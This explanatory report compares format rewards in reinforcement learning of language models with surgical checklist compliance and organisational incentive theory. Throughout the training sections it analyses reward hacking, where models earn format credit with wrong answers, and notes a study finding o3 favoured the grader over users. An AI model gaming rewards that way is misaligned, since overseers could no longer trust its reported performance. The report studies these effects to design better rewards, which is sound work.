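# Format rewards in language model training and checklist compliance in organizations: when form separates from substance

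## Rewards for format and checklists for procedure

A format reward is a score that a language model receives in training when its output has a required form, such as a final answer in a box or reasoning between two tags. Developers usually pair it with a correctness reward, which the model receives only if the answer is right. Hospital safety checklists are comparable, because staff carry out a step and also mark on a sheet that they have done so. The box and the mark are useful because they normally accompany a correct answer or a completed step, but sometimes the answer is wrong or the step was not done.

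Suppose the answer to a word problem is 42, and a model in training writes its working between the required tags but ends with `\boxed{24}`. The response follows every format rule and is wrong, yet many reward schemes would give it partial credit. This can lead to the most common complaint in the community threads covered by *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training: the format reward is 1.0 while accuracy is exactly zero. People ask whether this is a bug, but it happens because the model has learned to earn the points it can get.

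Under the surgical checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO), the team stops just before the first cut and confirms aloud the patient, the site and the operation. In the manual for the first edition, WHO (2008) told staff to leave the box for this step empty until the surgeon, the anaesthesia professional and the nurse had each agreed. If a nurse in a hurry ticks it while the surgeon is still washing and nobody has spoken, the patient's file records a check that nobody performed.

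### How a model learns from answers a program can check

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one partly by chance. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rates the responses by fixed rules, so the tasks, mostly mathematics and code, must have answers that a program can check.

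The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a reason for preferring rules in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that rates responses, and DeepSeek found that such networks may suffer from reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the trained model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. One round of training with rules goes roughly like this:

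1. The model answers the same question several times. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question; Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, sampled 64.
2. An answer extractor, a small program, looks for the final answer in each response.
3. A grader compares that answer with a reference. For code it runs the program instead. The French company Mistral, in *Magistral* (2025), ran each program on 20 tests and paid only if it passed them all.
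4. The training algorithm makes some of the responses more likely and others less likely.

For the last step, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The distance from the average, called the advantage, determines how strongly training adjusts that likelihood. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well a response should do. GRPO uses the group average instead. Both algorithms also limit how much a single update can change the model.

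Each response's advantage is relative to its group, so a group in which all responses score the same provides no training signal, and Mistral discarded such groups. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a response scores higher than others in its group only because its tags are in order, training reinforces the tags along with the reasoning and answer, even if the reasoning and answer are poor.

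### Why the answer needs a form

A person who reads "so the total comes to 42 dollars" knows what the answer is. A program has to find it, and responses can put it almost anywhere: after a dollar sign, in the middle of a sentence, before or after other numbers from the question. The obvious shortcut is to take the last number in the text, and *What Broke & Why* explains why it goes wrong. In one of the book's own evaluations, the model's reasoning used up the whole limit of 512 tokens before it got to the boxed answer. The extractor fell back on a loose pattern and picked up an intermediate number, so the model looked broken. With a higher limit, the separate reasoning mode off and an extractor that read only the box, the same model scored 90.5%. (Its untrained counterpart scored 89.5%, a difference well within the noise on 200 questions.)

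The book's remedy is to fix one place for the answer, and to compare values rather than strings, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. If that place is empty, the extractor should not guess, because one that searches the text for anything resembling an answer will also reward text that only resembles one.

The extractors in use vary. The strict extractor in *What Broke & Why* returns nothing unless the response has exactly one box. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes one that takes the last box, however many there are. A response with two boxes and the right answer in the second therefore fails with the first extractor and passes with the other. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the last box, or any text after the word "answer" if there is no box. It then requires an exact character match, so 0.5 fails when the key has 1/2.

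An extractor can miss a correct answer because of where it appears. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from a multiple-choice science question. A base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After further training, the model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit just to the second.

### Other reasons for rewarding form

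Tool calls, like grading, depend on form. When a model calls a tool, such as a calendar or a search engine, another program has to read the call, usually in a strict notation called JSON, and the call won't run if it doesn't parse. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on training small models to use tools, therefore sets the reward to zero for invalid JSON or any text outside it. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate software through its screen, the format check covers both the tags and whether the action parses. It has a weight of only 0.1, so most of the reward depends on choosing the right action. In these cases form is part of the substance, but a small part, since a call that parses can still send the wrong request to the wrong tool.

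Tags around the reasoning separate the draft from the answer, so that software can show, hide or grade one without the other. They can also get a model to reason at length. *Structure Over Scale* gives a reward of 0.375 for a proper closing tag after the reasoning and another 0.375 for any content after that tag. These rewards are meant to discourage empty reasoning and endless loops without first training the model on worked examples.

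Some format rewards are meant to make the output easier to read. Models rewarded only for correctness sometimes switch languages while reasoning. Early versions of Mistral's model mixed English, Chinese and Russian in text that was coherent but unpleasant to read, so Mistral added 0.1 to the reward whenever the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. DeepSeek also added a reward for consistent language after its first reasoning model had the same problem.

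### Form required, form paid for, form as a gate

That first model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, and much later work followed its reward design. DeepSeek trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The reward had an accuracy part for correct answers and a format part for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags. According to a revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the two parts had equal weight. DeepSeek deliberately limited the format rules to structure, without requiring reflection or any particular method, to see what the model would develop unaided.

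The reward gives points for putting tags around the reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. It gives none for the box around a mathematical answer, which only marks the text to be extracted and checked. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, gives the typical format reward as 1 for correct form and 0 or −1 for a lapse, the same scale as the accuracy reward.

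Hu and colleagues, at the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, left out the format reward when they trained Open-Reasoner-Zero. The model earned 1 if the text between its answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise. It still had to use the tags, because the scoring ignored any answer outside them, but it earned nothing extra for doing so. Hu and colleagues report that the base model often produced the right format from the start and soon did so reliably, and they argue that more complicated rewards leave room for reward hacking. Their prompt helped, since it spelled out the answer tags more than once and ended with the opening reasoning tag already in place.

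A reward can treat form in three ways. It can require form, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero, where a response is rewarded only if its answer is correct and its form is right. An additive reward gives credit for form even if the answer is wrong. A gated reward counts form only if the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* recommends this third approach, multiplying the scores for form and correctness instead of adding them. If both scores are all or nothing, multiplying them gives the same reward as requiring form. The two differ when the gated reward still gives some credit for a correct answer in poor form.

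| Reward | Right answer, good form | Right answer, bad form | Wrong answer, good form | Wrong answer, bad form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: Hu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid for, equal weights: DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each part worth 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paid for, below accuracy: *Structure Over Scale* | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Required and also paid for: *Magistral* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
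| Gated, with illustrative values | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, "bad form" means that the tags are missing but the extractor can still read the answer. With equal weights, a correct answer without tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them. *Structure Over Scale* breaks that tie by capping the format bonus at 0.75, expressly to prevent reward hacking.

Mistral's design combines a format requirement with additive rewards. A response that breaks the format gets 0 and is not graded further. One that follows it gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct. The reward for format alone is the smallest among the additive schemes here, but a correct answer outside the box scores below a wrong answer inside it. Some designers would defend that order. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives no reward for a correct number without the required structure because its designers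 consider such a number suspect.

### The surgical checklist

The WHO checklist came out of a campaign to reduce deaths and complications from surgery. The revised version in WHO (2009) fits 19 items on one page and divides an operation into three phases:

- Sign In, before anaesthesia. The team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and consent, and checks the mark on the skin, the anaesthesia equipment and the sensor for blood oxygen. It also goes over allergies, the airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
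- Time Out, before the first cut. Everyone gives a name and a role. The team confirms the patient, the procedure and the site, and asks whether the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each mention what worries them about the case.
- Sign Out, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the name of the procedure, the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, and the labels on any specimens. The team then discusses equipment problems and the plan for recovery.

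One person, often a nurse who is not assisting at the table, leads the checks and can hold the team back until each step is done. The team does nearly all of the checks aloud. WHO's 2009 manual warns that the list will probably be far less effective if it is only written, and says that "the goal is not rote recitation". WHO wants teams to do the checks every time and to talk to each other. According to its *Patient safety* (2014), people who have spoken once in the room, even just to introduce themselves, are more likely to speak up later if something worries them, which matters most for junior staff.

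Between the 2008 and 2009 editions of the manual, the wording of the coordinator's responsibility changed from "checking the boxes on the list" to "performing the safety checks". Even under the 2008 edition, however, if the team had to skip the identity check in an emergency, or go ahead without an oxygen sensor to save a life, they were to leave the box unchecked so that the sheet would show what had not been done.

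### What counts as form and as substance

For a language model, surface conformity means that the output matches the template, which a few lines of code can check on every response. Substance, in these training schemes, means that the answer is correct. The grader can check that on every response too, but only through the extractor, so the measure of substance depends on form. If a model starts putting its answers where the extractor can find them, measured accuracy rises even if the answers are no better. Distinguishing better formatting from better answers requires a second reading of the same responses by a human, another model, or an extractor that accepts an answer wherever it appears. A correct final answer also may not be all one wants, and the grader doesn't check how the model reached it.

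In surgery, surface conformity is the tick or the signature, and substance is the act behind it. Somebody looked at the mark on the skin, the people concerned were present and listening, and a doubt would have stopped the operation. Some items leave a trace that others can check afterwards, such as the time of an antibiotic dose. For the introductions and the exchange of concerns, the substance is the conversation itself, and a tick without it records nothing. *Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks*, a field study, reports that staff were less able to ask meaningful questions where the list became a "tick box" exercise.

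Hospitals can easily count ticked boxes from records, but somebody has to watch the team or listen to a recording to check that it carried out the steps. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, point out that published figures on "compliance" mix these measures. Some studies count a checklist as complete when the responsible person has signed it, some when the team has used all three sections, and others only when someone has read every item aloud. Fridrich and colleagues used hospital records and counted a section as applied if at least one item was completed, even though the Time Out section alone had as many as 22 items on some lists. They warn that such rates reveal very little about how well a team uses the list, and that high rates can create a false sense of safety.

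WHO suggests measuring more than whether the boxes were ticked. Its suggested measures include whether the surgeon marked the site, whether the team confirmed the patient's identity aloud with everyone present, and infections and deaths after surgery. The checklist is ultimately meant to reduce infections and deaths, but these have many other causes, so a hospital cannot tell from them alone whether anyone carried out the checks.

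## What the reward arithmetic predicts

GRPO turns rewards into advantages with a short formula, which by itself predicts a good deal about when a model will pick up form without substance. For each response in a group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean, so dividing by it puts every group on the same scale. A few invented groups of eight answers show how this affects a format reward.

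### A group with no correct answer

Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times. All eight answers are wrong, but five have the required form. If form earns 1 point, the rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The five well-formed wrong answers get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. (Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the standard deviation. That shrinks every figure by about 6% and changes none of the comparisons.)

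Cutting the format reward to 0.1 would not help in this group, because the advantages would stay at +0.77 and −1.29. The gaps between the rewards would be ten times smaller, but so would the standard deviation.

Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages depend on the weight given to form. They are +0.375 and −0.625 if form is worth 1, and a tenth of that if it is worth 0.1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that some versions of GRPO omit the division, including the one behind DeepSeek-V3.2. Even then, a small weight limits the influence of form only if other training signals are stronger. Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales its steps relative to the recent size of the gradients, so if hardly any answers are correct on any question, a weak signal about form can still produce nearly full-size steps.

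The additive reward is C + wF and the gated reward is C × (1 + wF), where C is correctness and F is form, each 0 or 1, and w is the weight on form. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, the additive reward reduces to wF, so GRPO trains on form alone. The gated reward is 0 for all eight, so every advantage is 0 and the question produces no update, apart from any separate penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

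With gating, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, not even where to put its answer. A base model that rarely uses the box and rarely gets the answer right could go a long time without a useful update. This is probably the best argument for rewarding form early in training.

The push toward form also stops on its own. If seven of the eight wrong answers are well formed, those seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the last gets −2.65. Once all eight are well formed, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. This fits the complaint in *What Broke & Why* about a format reward of 1.0 alongside an accuracy of zero. On questions the model never gets right, training teaches the form and then stops until a correct answer turns up by chance. Before it stops, it reinforces bad reasoning along with the tags.

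### A correct answer in the wrong place

Now suppose one of the eight answers is badly formed but correct and still readable by the extractor, four are well formed but wrong, and three are both badly formed and wrong. With 1 point each for correctness and form, the correct answer and the four well-formed wrong ones each get 1 point. The advantages are again +0.77 for these five and −1.29 for the other three. Because GRPO computes advantages from the total reward alone, it reinforces the correct answer exactly as strongly as each of the well-formed wrong ones.

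A smaller weight on form does help here, because one correct answer is enough to preserve the difference in scale between the rewards for correctness and form. With form worth 0.1, the correct answer gets +2.62 and the well-formed wrong answers get −0.24. The weight cancels only when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, since form is then the only thing that varies.

Strict format rules can waste a correct answer. If a response earns its point only by being both correct and in the required format, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero, all eight rewards in this group are 0 and the correct answer has no effect on training. Mistral's rule does worse here because it rewards only the well-formed wrong answers, so training makes the correct answer less likely, along with the three responses that were both wrong and badly formatted.

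In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a different remedy, GDPO, which computes an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages. Only one of the eight answers in this group is correct, so it gets +2.65 for correctness and the others get −0.38. Four of the eight are well formed, so they get +1 for form and the other four get −1. The totals are 1.65 for the correct answer, which is badly formed, 0.62 for the well-formed wrong answers and −1.38 for the rest. GDPO then rescales these totals across the whole batch of questions, which leaves their order unchanged.

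| Reward | Correct, bad form (1 answer) | Wrong, good form (4 answers) | Wrong, bad form (3 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, form worth 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Additive, form worth 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| GDPO, equal weights, before rescaling | +1.65 | +0.62 | −1.38 |
| Gated, badly formed correct answer worth 0.8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO separates the correct answer from the wrong ones, but with equal weights it still reinforces wrong answers for their form. It also changes nothing in the first group, where no answer is correct, so the correctness part is zero and form still contributes +0.77 and −1.29. GDPO does preserve the weights, because it applies them after normalizing. A format reward with a weight of 0.1 therefore contributes only +0.077 and −0.129 in the first group, which is small compared with the contributions in groups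 where correctness varies.

Normalizing each reward separately can also produce no update. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Two well-formed wrong answers and one badly formed correct answer would make such a group. The three totals are equal, so GRPO gives no update. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, which is right for each reward taken alone. But if the rewards have equal weights, each response's two advantages add up to zero, so GDPO gives an update only when the weights differ.

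### What happened when NVIDIA tried it

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling. They trained small models from the Qwen2.5 family for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question. Form earned 0 or 1. Correctness ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool's name, the parameter names and their contents matched the reference. The results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a public benchmark of function calls and averaged over five runs, were:

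| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the 3-billion-parameter model the advantage of GDPO over GRPO was smaller, 40.9% against 39.2% in accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% in format.

In the row without the division, the model improved at choosing and filling in calls almost as much as under ordinary GRPO, but it never produced the full required structure. The benchmark evidently gives credit for calls outside that structure, since accuracy would otherwise have been zero too. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropping the division made training unstable. The reward scales may also have contributed. Without the division, correctness rewards within a group can differ by up to 6 points and format rewards by at most 1, so correctness can easily outweigh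 format. That would explain why the model failed to learn the format, but not why it lost the little format compliance it had.

The mathematics experiments used length in place of form. A response earned 1 point if it stayed within 4,000 tokens and another if its answer was correct. Length is a fair stand-in because it is also a surface property, and a model can meet the limit without solving the problem. The models were two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

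On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The other two models also did worse on AIME after either kind of training, so GDPO's advantage here is that it shortened answers with less loss of accuracy. The share of the smallest model's AIME responses that exceeded the length limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5%. Accuracy did rise on several easier benchmarks, though.

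Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the influence of the length reward. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model broke the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Gating, which let a response earn the length point only if it was also correct, worked better, and correctness dipped only slightly at the start. With GDPO, the model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO and the same gate, it scored 53.3%. This is good evidence that an easy reward can crowd out a hard one even at a reduced weight, but less direct evidence about tags and boxes, which seldom compete with correctness the way a length limit does.

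### Why hard problems favor form

The groups of eight are individual examples, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the general tendency in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. A correct answer receives a reward of α, a wrong answer in the right form receives β, and anything else receives γ. They assume that every correct answer is also well formed, and they examine how training changes the reasoning before the answer.

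The result is that each update pulls the model toward a blend of two kinds of reasoning: the kind it currently writes when it ends up correct, and the kind it writes when it ends up in the right form. The shares in the blend depend on two products:

- for correctness, (α − β) × the model's chance of being correct
- for form, (β − γ) × its chance of using the right form

On a hard problem, a model might get the answer right 2% of the time and the form right 90% of the time. With equal weights, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, α is 2, β is 1 and γ is 0. The products are 0.02 and 0.9, so reasoning that leads to correct answers makes up about 2% of the blend. With Mistral's values of 1, 0.1 and 0, that share is 17%. On an easier problem that the model gets right 60% of the time, the share is 86% with Mistral's values. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model will tend to game the reward on problems that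 are hard to solve but easy to format.

How much damage this does depends on the problem. If 90% of the responses are already well formed, the reasoning behind them is close to the model's ordinary reasoning, so training toward it changes the model little. The harm is greater if some style of reasoning produces the right form much more reliably than others. For instance, a response that guesses early will close its tags before running out of tokens more often than one that works through the problem.

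Only the differences between α, β and γ matter in the formula, so subtracting the same amount from all three changes nothing. Making the reward for wrong answers negative therefore doesn't help in itself. Zhang and colleagues report two scales from attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. One gives 1 for good form and 0 for a lapse, and the other gives 1 and −1. The second scale doubles β − γ, and with it the incentive for good form.

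Zhou and colleagues propose dividing each part of the reward by the model's success rate on it, so that each part's share of the blend stays fixed however hard the problem is. Mistral's values would give 90% to correctness and 10% to form. Like GDPO, this puts the two rewards on comparable scales, but under either method a sample with no correct answers still contains information only about form. The derivation covers plain reward maximization, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The paper's experiments concern a different training method and do not test the result.

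### Why a trick that works everywhere spreads

The arithmetic so far treats each question separately, but the same parameters produce the answers to all of them, so an update on one question changes the answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer exactly. The model learned single-digit multiplication on 64 questions. For each question, the grader accepted the right product and one wrong number. In some runs each question had its own wrong number, and in others many or all of the questions shared one. The grader made the same number of mistakes in every run.

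If the grader accepts a wrong number on one question, training makes that number more likely there and, through the shared parameters, on other questions too. Wherever the grader rejects the number, it scores below the group's average and training makes it less likely. A trick that works on only one of 64 questions is therefore discouraged by training on the other 63, which doesn't happen if it works on all of them. Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule that a wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the right one when the share of questions on which the grader accepts it is larger than the model's overall pass rate. This share gives more weight to questions where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer.

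Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded probability was on wrong answers. Under GRPO with groups of eight, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each question had its own wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all the questions shared one. With plain gradient descent, the shared wrong answer displaced the correct answers entirely, and true accuracy fell to zero. With Adam at the learning rate that Li and colleagues selected, ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ended with shares from 2% to 56%, five below the original 13% and five above it. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs.

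Li and colleagues then gave each question its own copy of the model, so the questions no longer shared parameters but everything else stayed the same. The effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared, and accuracy stayed at 96% even when all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer.

An additive format reward looks a lot like the shared wrong answer in Li and colleagues' multiplication task, because the same tags earn reward on every question and are never penalized. Gating changes this, since a well-formed wrong answer then earns nothing on any question. The comparison is limited because the wrong number in the multiplication task earned the full reward, whereas form usually earns only part of it. Li and colleagues also put the wrong answers into the model's initial training themselves, and they haven't tested the effect on a full-sized language model.

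The experiment on repairing the grader is still useful in practice because it shows that counting grading errors is not enough to compare repairs. Two repairs removed the same number of mistakes, one by fixing a wrong answer that all the questions shared and the other by fixing scattered ones. Fixing the shared one left the model up to 38 percentage points more accurate.

Format rewards can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, which the advantage replaces in training. In a small simulation with GRPO, a trait that had no part in the reward became more common when it occurred with high reward and less common when it occurred with low reward, as expected. A trait that no response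 displayed could not change.

The first group of eight shows how this could work for form. Suppose four of the five well-formed wrong answers are short, but only one of the three badly formed answers is short, because the other two ran out of tokens before the box. Multiplying each answer's advantage by 1 if it is short and 0 if it is long gives an average of about +0.23 across the group. Short answers therefore become more likely, although the reward does not measure length and none of the answers is correct.

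Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In the model, sufficiently varied training lets even an initially rare strategy of seeking reward prevail. Putting an answer in a box is a simple strategy that works across tasks, since it earns the same bonus in algebra and geometry.

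It is less clear whether models go on from particular tricks to a general habit of pleasing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward, and found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run favored the grader over users or developers more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A fixed template can spread whether or not models develop this general habit, because it needs only a reward that is available on every question.

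### When guessing beats "I don't know"

A response of "I don't know" may or may not count as good form, and that choice can decide whether a model guesses. The calculation here is this report's own and comes from none of the papers above. It assumes that:

- a correct answer earns 1, good form earns f, and an error costs c
- every attempted answer is well formed
- "I don't know" earns nothing for correctness and costs nothing
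- the model has a chance p of being right, can tell roughly what p is, and ends up doing whatever earns more on average

An attempt then earns f + p − c(1 − p) on average. If "I don't know" counts as valid form, it earns f. Both choices then earn the format reward, so it doesn't affect the decision, and the model should answer when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If "I don't know" does not count as valid form, it earns 0, and the model should answer when p is greater than (c − f)/(1 + c). This threshold is lower because the format reward offsets some of the penalty for a wrong answer.

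With a gated format reward, form adds f only to correct answers. "I don't know" earns 0 whatever its form, and the model should answer when p is greater than c/(1 + c + f). With c = 1, the lowest chance of being right at which guessing pays is:

| Format reward f | "I don't know" is valid form | "I don't know" is not valid form | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
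| 1 | 50% | 0% | 33% |

In the last row, if "I don't know" doesn't count as valid format, the additive format reward fully offsets the penalty for a wrong answer, so even a model with a 1% chance of being right does better to guess. Gating also lowers the confidence threshold for guessing, because it increases the reward for a correct answer, but it can never lower the threshold to zero as long as errors are penalized.

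Letting the model write "I don't know" in the box and still earn the format reward can discourage guessing only if the grader scores an abstention differently from an error. If the grader only compares the contents of the box with the reference answer, it marks "I don't know" as wrong. The abstention then earns f − c, and a guess has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, whatever the values of f and c.

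Real training does not fully meet these assumptions. A model may estimate its chances of being right poorly, and GRPO can reinforce only what appears in its samples, so a model that never writes "I don't know" cannot learn to write it more often. A single group still shows which answers training favors. Many reward schemes do not penalize wrong answers. If such a scheme also has no format reward, a question that the model always gets wrong produces no update, so training does not discourage the model from answering "I don't know". With a format reward of 0.1, if the three badly formed answers in the first group of eight are all "I don't know" written outside the box, the five wrong guesses get +0.77 and the three "I don't know" answers get −1.29. If each wrong guess also lost 1 point, the signs would reverse, and the "I don't know" answers would get +1.29.

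## What theories of organizations predict

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of what they want from their staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave an economic analysis of it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed salary would be better. Sociologists have a rival explanation for empty procedures, which is that organizations maintain them for outsiders to see, whether or not any employee earns more by following them.

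### Paying for the part that shows

In the economic model, a worker chooses how much effort, t₁ and t₂, to put into each of two tasks. The employer sees only a noisy measure of the first, x = t₁ + noise, and pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the rate for measured results and β is a fixed salary. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize the wage minus their personal cost, C(t₁, t₂). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some of both tasks without a bonus because, up to a point, they don't mind working.

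Suppose that, without a bonus, a teacher spends 4 hours a week on tested skills and 4 on untested ones. Let u and v be the extra hours spent on each, and let the cost to the teacher of departing from this preferred schedule be ½u² + ½v² + kuv. Extra work on one task makes extra work on the other more tiring if k is positive and less tiring if k is negative. The school then introduces a bonus of 3 for each extra hour on tested skills, as reflected in test scores. The teacher's bonus minus this cost is greatest when u + kv = 3 and v + ku = 0.

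| Situation | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 |
| Bonus, tasks help each other (k = −0.5) | 8 | 6 |
| Bonus, tasks independent (k = 0) | 7 | 4 |
| Bonus, tasks compete (k = 0.5) | 8 | 2 |

The bonus draws effort away from untested skills only when the two tasks compete. If they help each other, the untested skills gain too.

The best size for the bonus also depends on k. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 3 to the school and an extra hour on untested skills is worth 6. If the teacher doesn't mind an uncertain wage, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to a bonus of 3 − 6k. That is 6 when the tasks help each other, 3 when they are independent and zero when they compete. In the last case, a bonus of 3 would add four hours on tested skills, worth 12, and take away two hours on untested skills, also worth 12, so the teacher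 would work harder with no gain to the school.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the worker can move effort freely between the tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, because any bonus on the measured task then drives effort on the other to zero. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely pay for finishing on time, although delays are common. A homeowner cannot easily specify or monitor care and attention to detail. Commercial buyers, whose projects are more standardized, can monitor quality, and their contracts often reward finishing on time.

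A tick on a checklist doesn't fit this model well because it takes almost no effort. It is closer to another case Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for, in which a worker can raise the measure through an activity other than the one the employer wants, such as manipulating accounts. If a check takes two minutes and a tick takes two seconds, rewarding ticks gives nobody a reason to do the check, just as an additive format reward gives a model no reason to get the answer right. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop checking either, since a nurse who would have done the check anyway loses only two seconds. Ticking starts to compete with checking when the team is short of time, or when the paperwork grows long enough to take time away from the checks.

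Besides weakening incentives, an employer in the model can divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. That works only if the tasks can be separated. Ticking a checklist item and doing the check can't safely be separated, since a tick by someone who did not witness the check is weak evidence that it was done.

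### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr made a similar point without equations in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes the health claims division of a large insurance company. The company judged accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint, but customers complained about underpayments and rarely about overpayments. Writing to a doctor to clear up a doubtful claim would have hurt another target, the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

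The raises made things worse because they rewarded attendance more than the performance the company hoped for. Outstanding workers got 5%, ordinary ones 4% and grossly negligent ones 3%, so careful work earned very little extra, but three absences or late arrivals within six months cost a worker the entire raise. The rule did not reliably improve attendance either, because an absence counted once however many days it lasted. An employee close to the limit could stay at home until an earlier absence was more than six months old.

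In the multitask model, the two-day target and the attendance rule pose different problems. The target competed with accuracy because checking a claim took time. A person at a desk can still do careful work, so the attendance rule didn't conflict with accuracy, but the company got little care because it paid almost nothing for it.

Kerr chose his examples because they illustrate his point. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. This suggests that the fees influenced the findings, but Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid a flat fee, and families may mostly bring clear cases to court.

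In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his work on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. Applied to checklists, Goodhart's law predicts that ticked boxes reflect completed checks fairly well until a hospital makes the tick rate a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that heavy use of a number in social decisions corrupts both the number and the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore predicts that the checking itself also gets worse.

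Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are different claims, and the teacher's table shows when each applies. When the tasks are independent, the bonus raises test scores and leaves untested skills unchanged. The scores are then no longer a good guide to teaching as a whole, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the teaching itself is not harmed. Campbell's law also predicts harm, which occurs only in the last row, where the tasks compete.

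### Procedures for the benefit of outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal charts and rules kept multiplying even though researchers kept finding that organizations did not follow them. They argued that laws, professions and public opinion establish certain departments, programs and procedures as marks of a properly run organization. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money, support and protection from charges of negligence. A company needs No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them. It may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and because managers can cite them as proof of prudence if their plans fail.

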